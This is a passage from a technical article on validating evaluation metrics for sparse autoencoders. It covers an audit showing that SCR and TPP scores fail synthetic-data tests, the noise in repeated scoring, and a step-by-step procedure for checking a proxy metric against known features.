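The main weakness of probing accuracy is that it saturates. For single features, accuracy with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Improving MCC across that whole range would therefore change accuracy by less than 0.01. The noise measurements below show that ordinary probing with five latents can't reliably detect a difference that small on a real language model.

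### TPP and SCR

At its usual setting, TPP had no correlation with MCC and a correlation of −0.69 with F1, so SAEs whose latents detected their features better tended to score lower. Removing more latents raised the correlation with MCC to 0.60, but the negative control failed at every setting. TPP scores tracked MCC better for uncovered features than for covered ones. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to some mixing between the two groups of features.

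Some of these correlations may come from L0. In these SAEs, MCC stayed level or rose with L0, while F1 mostly fell. Any score that rises with L0 will tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, even if it is otherwise unrelated to the features. The reported correlations pool all seven L0 values, so they can't rule this out for TPP or probing.

SCR's correlation with MCC depends on how many latents are removed. It was 0.65 at the usual setting, −0.31 with 50 latents removed, and −0.64 with 500. A researcher who used SCR with 500 latents removed would tend to prefer the worse SAE.

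Even at the usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle. This is a more serious problem than an imperfect correlation. Every SCR task used covered features, and no SAE can represent those features better than the oracle, so the 11 higher scores must reflect something other than recovery.

SCR also depends on the batch size used to train its internal classifier. Across all the SAEs, including the oracle and some deliberately damaged ones, its correlation with MCC was 0.79 at the standard batch size of 16 and 0.54 at 64.

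### Damaged SAEs

Chanin ran all six metrics on two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope SAE, one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents and one with random weights and the same L0.

Shuffling the decoder left sparse probing and interpretability scores unchanged, while RAVEL scores collapsed. It also reduced the SCR score from 0.208 to −0.002 and the TPP score from 0.046 to 0.004. Chanin counts both as clear passes. The TPP pass is doubtful because the original SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs. SCR clearly detected the damage but can't reliably rank intact SAEs, so passing this kind of control is weak evidence that a metric can compare two reasonable SAEs.

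The SAE with random weights scored lower than the original on all six metrics, but some of its scores were high enough that someone who saw nothing else could mistake it for a mediocre SAE. It scored 0.744 on sparse probing with five latents, compared with 0.858 for the original, and 0.694 on interpretability, compared with 0.790.

### Changing the artificial data

Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of SynthSAEBench to check whether the correlations depended on one dataset. Features fired half as often in the first version and 1.5 times as often in the second, and their strengths varied 2.5 times as much in the third. He trained five new SAEs on each version.

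| Correlation with MCC among the trained SAEs | Original data | Half as often | 1.5 times as often | More varied strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single covered features | 0.49 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

Chanin argues that SCR's change from 0.90 to −0.10 is too large to be sampling noise in the tasks. But each correlation comes from only five SAEs and one set of tasks, and by a standard approximation, the difference is not statistically significant with so few SAEs. The evidence against SCR from the original 35 SAEs is much stronger.

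Chanin attributes the zero for probing to MCC not rising steadily with L0 in that dataset, and does not count it as a failure of probing. But a metric that tracks MCC should also fall when MCC falls. With five SAEs the zero could be chance, but it is what we would expect if probing accuracy mostly followed L0.

The negative control for probing also weakened. With the oracle and damaged SAEs included, its correlation for single uncovered features rose from 0.23 in the original data to 0.73 when features fired more often and to 0.67 when strengths varied more. According to Chanin, this is because a probe can detect a more frequent feature indirectly, through latents for other features that tend to fire with it.

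TPP seems to do better on the altered data, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.77 for covered features. These values are misleading because they also include the oracle and three damaged SAEs, which make up four of the nine SAEs in each dataset. Suppose a metric and MCC both put the oracle first and the two SAEs with random weights last, and the metric orders the other six at random. Its average correlation with MCC would be

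$$1 - \frac{6 \times 35}{9 \times 80} \approx 0.71,$$

where 35 is the expected sum of squared rank differences for six items in random order. TPP could therefore get these correlations without ranking the trained SAEs correctly at all.

### How much a score changes on the same SAE

To measure reseed noise, Chanin evaluated one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed. If a metric's scores have a standard deviation of $s$ over these runs, the difference between two SAEs that are each evaluated once is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds

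$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s .$$

The factor $\sqrt 2$ appears because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$ is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
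| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

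TPP is worst at its usual setting of 10 latents. Its mean score there was 0.025, which is below the smallest reliable difference of about 0.039 given by the formula.

RAVEL averages two scores, one for making the intended edit and one for preserving other facts. These had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average varied by only 0.001 because they moved in opposite directions, so only the average is a reliable summary. The opposite movement suggests that some runs edited more strongly, which changed the intended fact more often but also disturbed more of the others.

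Evaluating each SAE several times helps. With $S$ runs of each, the threshold becomes $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$, which is about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. The paper gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which are lower than its own formula implies.

The table is only a guide for other SAEs. Chanin repeated the measurements on a smaller Gemma SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern was similar, but standard deviations differed by up to about a factor of two. SCR with 500 latents removed was an exception, with a standard deviation of 0.060 on GPT-2 small.

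Reseeding also covers only one source of error. For automated interpretability, it does not vary the text source or the model that writes the explanations, both of which affected the scores of individual latents in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments. Nor does it show how much retraining the SAE would change a score.

### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin next trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 27 points during training. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with an L0 of 50 or 100. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and the overall RAVEL score improved throughout.

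TPP rose in all four SAEs with 10 latents removed but fell in all four with 50 or more removed. SCR also fell in all four with 50 or more removed, and it fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at the usual setting of 10. In the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 50, SCR at this setting fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens in the calculation. That is three times the smallest reliable difference for SCR at that setting.

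These results seem to contradict *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both metrics and found that scores rose on average during training. But the SAEs in that paper trained for only about 200 million tokens, and SCR reached 85% of its final value within the first 20 million. Chanin excluded the first 100 million tokens from his calculation. SCR may therefore rise quickly at first and then slowly decline, and a short run would miss the decline.

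A falling score is evidence against a metric only if the SAE is improving, which is a reasonable assumption but not guaranteed by training. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, an SAE with too low an L0 moved away from the correct features as it trained. They estimated the right L0 for Gemma-2-2B at around 200, higher than that of any of the four SAEs here. Still, with 50 or more latents removed, SCR fell in all four SAEs and also correlated negatively with MCC on the artificial data, where quality was known. With the usual 10 removed, SCR fell only in the BatchTopK SAEs and its correlation with MCC was positive, so that decline is weaker evidence against SCR.

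### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ in one small design choice. Chanin imitated this with four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested levels each training step used. He trained each version from three random seeds and scored it at nine points after a warm-up period.

He then split the variance of each metric's scores into three parts: differences between the four versions, differences between seeds of the same version, and changes between checkpoints in one run. The share that matters for choosing a version is

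$$\text{share}_{\text{version}} = \frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}} .$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 metrics scored above 0.20, counting each setting as a separate metric. Four of them are basic measures such as squared error and the fraction of latents that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with one latent (0.27), sae-probes with five latents (0.25) and RAVEL (0.25).

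RAVEL's place on this list is less certain than the threshold suggests. The simulations treated every score as independent, but scores from the same training run share the effects of its seed. A standard F-test accounts for this by comparing the differences between versions with the differences between seeds. Applying it to the published shares gives a p-value of about 0.1 for RAVEL and about 0.01 or less for the two sae-probes settings.

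For sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. Training each version only once would therefore provide very little evidence about which is better, however often someone repeated the evaluation.

On nine of the metrics, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings, each seed had a different winner. That is fewer than the 13 or so of 34 (about 38%) expected if winners were completely random. Chanin presents the result as an illustration, not as separate evidence.

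The metrics also agreed with each other much less when the SAEs were similar. Their average rank correlation was 0.44 for the four SAEs in the longer training runs and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka versions. However, nobody knows whether the Matryoshka versions differ in how many features they recover, and if they don't, a metric that fails to separate them is correct.

### Why removing latents can penalise a good SAE

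SCR and TPP both remove a fixed number of latents, $N$, for each concept. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged in the 2024 paper that choosing $N$ was an open problem, because it isn't clear how many latents a good SAE should use for a concept. They increased $N$ until different SAEs had significantly different scores. That makes the metric more sensitive, but it doesn't ensure that the better SAE scores higher.

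The way the tests choose latents creates a further problem for TPP. In the 2024 paper, the score of latent $j$ for a concept is

$$I_j = \langle d_j, P\rangle\,\big(\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}\big),$$

where $P$ is the weight vector of the probe for that concept, and $\bar z_j^{+}$ and $\bar z_j^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on texts with and without the concept. TPP removes the $N$ latents with the highest scores.

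The following calculation, which is not in either paper, applies this rule to a perfect SAE. Suppose there are four professions, each with one latent that fires at strength 1 on that profession's texts and nowhere else. The dentist latent has a positive weight in the dentist probe and fires more on dentist texts, so its score is positive. The attorney latent has a negative weight in the dentist probe, because it is evidence against "dentist", and it fires less on dentist texts. Both factors are negative, so its score is also positive, and the attorney latent ranks as relevant to dentists. The same is true of the latents for the other two professions.

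With $N = 1$, TPP removes only the dentist latent. The dentist probe falls to 50% accuracy and the other probes are unaffected, so TPP is 0.5, the best possible value. With $N = 10$, it removes all four profession latents. Every probe then falls to 50%, and TPP is 0. An SAE that spread each profession over 20 latents could score higher, because the ten highest-scoring latents might all be dentist latents.

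SCR has a similar weakness. Its biased classifier sees only texts in which profession and gender go together, so suppose it relies equally on both. On texts with all four combinations, it is right whenever the two cues agree and has to guess when they conflict, which gives an accuracy of 75%. If the SAE is perfect, removing the gender latent raises accuracy to 100% and the SCR score is 1. If the test removes the profession latent as well, accuracy falls to 50% and the score is

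$$\frac{0.50 - 0.75}{1.00 - 0.75} = -1 .$$

A larger $N$ makes the test more likely to include the profession latent by mistake. A perfect SAE then loses all its information about profession, because that information is in one latent, while a worse SAE that spreads the same information over many latents loses only part of it.

These examples fit the results on artificial data, where SCR's correlation with MCC changed from positive to negative as $N$ grew. They could also explain the falling scores if longer training concentrates concepts in fewer latents, but neither paper tests this. The calculation can't be the whole explanation, because TPP's correlation with MCC rose with $N$ on the artificial data.

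### Low noise and validity

Chanin advises researchers not to use SCR or TPP and calls sae-probes the most reliable metric in the audit. The advantages of sae-probes are that it has low noise and can separate similar SAEs. The test against known features used one artificial version of sparse probing, so it doesn't show whether sae-probes tracks recovery better than the original metric.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues argue that low evaluation noise alone does not validate a score as a measure of recovery. They note that the audit recommends some metrics it never compared with known features. The main examples are automated interpretability and RAVEL, which could not run on artificial activations because interpretability scores need real text and RAVEL needs a language model to edit. Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen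 SAEs also scored close to fully trained ones on both metrics.

Reconstruction error can be a reliable metric without being a valid one. In the longer training runs, squared error separated SAEs better than any SAEBench task score did. But on SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and recovered features poorly. Shi and colleagues describe a language model in which one SAE used 593 latents for a high-variance direction that had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first position in the text, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for it.

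Their survey compares the metrics by what each one measures and what it leaves open:

| Metric | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces | Whether the reproduced directions affect the model's behaviour |
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the reconstruction in place | Which behaviour depends on the part that is missing |
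| Automated interpretability | How well a description predicts a latent's firing | Whether the model uses what the description names |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents reveal a labelled concept | Whether the model uses the concept |
| SCR and TPP | Change in a probe's accuracy after latents are removed | Whether those latents isolate the concept |
| RAVEL and other edits | Whether changing latents has the intended effect | Whether those latents are the model's own units |
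| MCC and coverage | Match with known directions or properties | Recovery of features outside the known list |

Shi and colleagues criticise SCR and TPP because the same probes select the latents and measure the effect. This is accurate for TPP, but it applies less directly to SAEBench's version of SCR, where a separate gender probe selects the latents.

Matryoshka SAEs led on five of SAEBench's eight metrics, including SCR and TPP, so the case for them is narrower without those two. Of the other three, the audit did not test absorption, could not test RAVEL against known features, and found that probing saturates. On the benchmark's web page, Karvonen and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs as only "near best" on sparse probing.

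The audit has other limits. All its training runs used Gemma-2-2B, and the four longest had one seed each. Its evidence on validity depends on a synthetic benchmark that Chanin helped build. He also co-authored SAEBench, so he was criticising metrics from his own earlier work.

A more serious concern is how well the synthetic data represent a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench carry over to real SAEs because the benchmark reproduces several known patterns. One is the strong performance of Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench, measured partly by SCR and TPP. The audit uses SynthSAEBench to reject those metrics, which weakens one of the reasons for trusting the synthetic data. The other patterns, such as the gap between SAE latents and supervised probes, do not depend on SCR or TPP.

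## How to validate a proxy metric, step by step

An evaluator can combine the tests from earlier sections into one procedure that starts on data with known features and ends on a real language model. This order puts the faster work first. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, training and scoring the SAEs on artificial data took roughly 80 hours on one H100 processor. Scoring the Gemma-2-2B SAEs at many points during training took 500 to 650 hours.

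### State the claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six kinds of claim that a score can support about a feature. The table applies each to a feature for French text.

| Claim | What it means for the French feature |
|---|---|
| Representation | The activations contain some information about whether the text is French |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder, such as a linear one, can read the feature accurately |
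| Identification | The SAE has found the feature's own direction |
| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same with the reconstruction in place |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Sparse probing, for example, tests accessibility, but researchers often use it to argue for identification. To validate it for that purpose, an evaluator has to show that SAEs with better probing scores also identify more features.

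The claim should be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "among SAEs of equal width, a higher SCR score with 10 latents removed means a higher MCC". It helps to choose the metric's settings and the recovery measure before seeing any results. Accepting a correlation with either MCC or latent F1, as Chanin does, is reasonable because they measure different things, but it gives a useless metric two chances to pass. If each test has a 5% chance of a false pass and the tests are independent, running two raises the chance of at least one false pass to about 10%. Trying three settings with two recovery measures makes six tests and raises it to about 26%. Real tests are correlated, so the increase would be smaller.

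### Choose a reference and check it

Artificial activations suit metrics that need only activations and labels. Chanin's version had 92 probing tasks, 60 groups of sibling features for TPP and 9 to 12 feature pairs for SCR, depending on the random seed. To prevent a few examples from determining the score, he used an SCR pair only if each of the four combinations of its features (both, only the first, only the second, neither) occurred at least 100 times in 60,000 activations.

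Metrics that need text or a running model require a trained network with partly known structure, such as the chess model. Shi and colleagues describe two useful checks from that study:

- Does the network represent the property at all? Linear probes had an F1 below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 strategic concepts, and the SAEs also did worst on those. A low SAE score there may reflect the network.
- Can something simpler explain a high score? At layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, the board reconstruction score was still 0.52 because many pieces remain on their starting squares. When the researchers left those squares out, it fell to 0.01.

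### Add controls with known answers

| Control | How to make it | What a valid metric should do |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Use the true directions and firing strengths | Rank it above every trained SAE |
| Random SAE | Randomise the weights and match L0 | Give it a clearly lower score |
| Permuted SAE | Shuffle the decoder directions among the latents | Give it a lower score, if the claim concerns what latents write |
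| Targets outside the SAE | Test features for which the SAE has no latent | Show no correlation with recovery |

Matching L0 matters because the number of active latents can change a score by itself. For the random version of a Gemma SAE, Chanin set a single firing threshold for all latents, which gave an L0 of 124.5 compared with the original's 124.7.

Sparse probing fails the permuted control because it uses only the encoder. It may still be a good measure of when latents fire, but it can't by itself support a claim about their directions.

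Chanin's oracle has an unfair advantage because its latents receive the exact firing strengths, which an encoder has to estimate from activations in which features overlap. A second oracle with the true directions and a trained encoder would give a more realistic estimate of the best possible score.

The targets outside the SAE also need checking, because Chanin only assumed which features the SAEs had learned. Since the features are known, an evaluator could look for the latent closest to each target and drop the target if any of the SAEs has learned it.

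### Score a panel of SAEs

The next step is to train SAEs that vary in quality, score them on the metric and on at least two recovery measures, and compute rank correlations. This calculation should exclude the controls, because a few extreme SAEs alone can produce a high correlation.

Fisher's approximation gives a rough 95% interval for a correlation $\rho$ among $n$ independent SAEs:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

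Among 35 SAEs, SCR has a correlation of 0.65 with MCC, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.81. SCR probably tracks MCC, but the relationship could be weak or strong. For the same correlation, the interval would be 0.21 to 0.87 with 15 SAEs, and still 0.52 to 0.75 with 100.

These intervals are too narrow if the SAEs are not independent. Chanin's 35 SAEs consist of five types at seven values of L0, and SAEs of the same type tend to resemble each other. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the metric and MCC rank the five types in the same order, with every SAE of a better type above every SAE of a worse one. The ranks 1 to 35 have a variance of 102. Ranks within a block of seven have a variance of 4, so differences between types account for the other 98. If the average correlation within types is $\rho_{\text{within}}$, the pooled correlation is

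$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{98 + 4\,\rho_{\text{within}}}{102}.$$

A metric that ranks the SAEs at random within each type would still have a pooled correlation of 0.96, and one that ranks them exactly backwards within each type would have 0.92. Either metric could help a researcher choose between these five types, but for choosing L0 the first would be useless and the second harmful.

An evaluator should therefore also compute the correlation within each type and average the results. For a useless metric, the average over five types with seven SAEs each would usually fall within about ±0.36. But SAEs of the same type in this panel differ mainly in L0, so a metric that rises with L0 can agree with MCC within a type too. To check for this, the evaluator can compare the five types at each fixed L0. Those seven comparisons reuse the same five types, so they provide much less evidence than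 35 independent SAEs would.

### Repeat the test on altered data

A metric may work only for one set of firing rates or feature strengths, so the test needs repeating with different ones. Such changes can also move the recovery measures in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for every type of SAE they tested. Strong activations made the feature directions easier to find, but weak ones became hard to distinguish from interference.

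Each altered dataset needs to be tested with the full panel of 35 SAEs. Chanin used five for each, and a random ordering of five SAEs has about a 4% chance (5 in 120) of giving a rank correlation of 0.90 or more. Fisher's approximation, which is crude for so few SAEs, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.90. Training all 35 SAEs takes less than 20 hours per dataset, so the larger test is practical.

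### Check noise and null baselines on a real model

A metric that passes on artificial data may still be too noisy to use on a language model. Before measuring noise, an evaluator should reproduce published scores to confirm that the software works. Chanin compared nine scores for a public SAE with the published values. Eight agreed to within 0.012, while SCR with 500 latents removed differed by 0.042. He also had to repair the RAVEL code, which crashed with a newer version of a library.

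The evaluator then scores one SAE several times with different random seeds, and separately retrains it with different seeds. With five evaluations, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

For the null baselines, Korznikov and colleagues offer a minimal protocol. They wrote it for researchers who propose a new type of SAE and want to use standard metrics as evidence that it learns meaningful features:

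1. Train the Frozen Decoder, Frozen Encoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. Start the Frozen Decoder from random directions that share the covariance of real activations, and the other two from uniformly random directions.
2. Score the new SAE and all three baselines on every metric used to support the claim.
3. Use several training seeds where feasible, to confirm that the gaps are stable.
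4. Interpret the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

You can use the same comparisons to test a metric by checking whether it distinguishes an established SAE from the baseline that randomises the relevant part. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one A100 processor, so three baselines with three seeds each would add about 108 hours.

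The baselines need checking too. On Llama-3-8B, the JumpReLU Frozen Decoder with the recommended starting directions had an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500 on every seed. This suggests that its latents never fired, in which case almost any SAE would beat it. With uniformly random starting directions, the same baseline reached 0.291 and 0.685. An evaluator should run the baseline with both kinds of starting directions and compare the SAE against the stronger result.

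### A worked example: 0.87 against 0.90

In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report an automated interpretability score of 0.87 for a partly frozen SAE and 0.90 for a fully trained one. In the main text, the lower score is 0.88. Each score comes from 200 latents in a single run.

Chanin's smallest reliable difference for this metric was 0.016, but he measured it on another SAE with 1,000 latents per run. Using 200 latents multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, which raises the threshold to about 0.035, above the observed gap of 0.03. Chanin's three runs with 200 latents had a standard deviation of 0.010, close to the 0.009 expected from this scaling. With a margin of error of 0.035, the true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.065, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the SAEs differ.

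Using more latents would make the comparison more reliable. In Chanin's measurements, using the same 1,000 latents in every run halved the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002, so the choice of latents accounted for about three-quarters of the variance. By the same scaling, a gap of 0.03 would be reliable with about 300 latents per SAE, and the gap of 0.02 implied by the main text with about 600.

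Scoring more latents would not remove the variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure this variation for interpretability, but across three training seeds, the trained SAE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.026 on one-latent probing and 0.049 on RAVEL. If interpretability scores had a standard deviation of only 0.011 across seeds, the choice of seeds alone could produce a gap of 0.03 between two individual SAEs.

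The comparison with guessing matters more than the gap between the two SAEs. The test had equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing would score 0.50. The partly frozen SAE, the Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline, scored 0.37 above that, and the trained SAE scored 0.40 above it. Even if the 0.03 gap is real, freely learned decoder directions account for less than a tenth of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. The learned encoder could still account for much of the rest, because the baseline has one too.

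### When features are not single directions

The procedure relies on synthetic data in which every feature is a direction and there is one correct list of features. Real networks may not work this way, so a metric could pass every synthetic test and still be misleading on a language model.

Some features may need more than one dimension, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge, citing *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle and computes "three days after Tuesday" by rotating around it. An SAE could learn one latent per day and reconstruct each point perfectly with one active latent. Each latent would have a simple explanation and a perfect probing score, but the seven explanations would not reveal the circle the model uses for the calculation.

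Curved features cause a further problem, because no number of latents is correct. Suppose a model represents the time of day as any position on a circle, and an SAE covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced latents, one of which fires at a time. The average share of the variance that it leaves unexplained is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

This is 2.3% for 12 latents and 0.6% for 24. Adding latents always improves the reconstruction, so explained variance would keep rising even though the model has only one feature.

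Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a different geometry in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which studies the vision model DINO. An attention head outputs a weighted average of several vectors, so its output lies inside a polytope, a shape with those vectors as corners. Because the weights add up to 1, increasing one must reduce others, whereas in the usual sum of features, each strength can change without affecting the rest.

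There may also be no single correct list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) raises this objection for SAEs. If a narrow SAE has one latent for dogs and a wide one has a latent for each breed, both may describe the model correctly at different levels of detail. An MCC computed against either set of latents would penalise the other SAE.

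Shi and colleagues describe a method that splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components. Results from this method suggest that the number of units need not depend on the size of the dictionary. When researchers varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In comparable dictionaries trained to imitate the network's layers, the number of active latents grew with dictionary size. But a stable number doesn't prove that the components are the right ones. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components still changed the model's output drastically.

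A weaker version of the uniqueness objection is that SAEs represent features through groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer individual latents, so groups would not be enough for the main uses of SAEs. They also found that the best frozen baseline was only 3.0% to 7.9% behind the trained SAE when probes could combine five latents. This is limited evidence against this objection, because a feature could involve many more than five latents.

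### How far the lower-bound argument goes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use their lower-bound argument to respond to researchers who blame SAE failures on features that are not linear directions. SAEs make mistakes even on data where every feature is a linear direction, so non-linear features can't be the whole explanation. By the same reasoning, if a metric ranks trained SAEs above an oracle that has every relevant feature, there is little reason to trust it on a model whose features are unknown.

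Failing this test is a good reason to reject a metric, but passing it is a poor reason to accept one, because it shows only that the metric worked under one set of assumptions. Chanin says that even the metrics that pass his checks may not be correct on language models.

Rejection is also less certain if the synthetic data are harder than real activations. SynthSAEBench chooses feature directions without regard to which features fire together. In the pentagon from the toy network, two features firing together could look exactly like a third firing alone. A trained network might limit this confusion by giving such pairs of directions to features that rarely fire together. Shi and colleagues treat synthetic results as evidence about the chosen generator, not about trained networks in general.

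The synthetic version of a metric can also differ from the real one. SAEBench averages each latent over a whole text before probing, but Chanin's synthetic probes classify single activation vectors. A failure on the synthetic version might not carry over to the real one.

There is little direct evidence on whether results from synthetic data transfer to real models. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's success on synthetic data carries over to Gemma-2-2B, but their evidence comes from the same proxy metrics they consider insufficient to establish feature learning. TopK could still recover more of Gemma's features than other SAEs do, even if those metrics don't show it.

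A better test of transfer would use synthetic data built on several rival assumptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add features that lie on curved surfaces, and a softmax version of mutual exclusion that imitates polytopes. They also suggest comparing SAE training on each kind of data with SAE training on language models, to learn which assumptions are realistic. For features with several dimensions, the evaluator would have to replace MCC with a measure of whether a group of latents spans the right space. A metric that ranked SAEs correctly on all these datasets would depend much less on any one theory of what features are.
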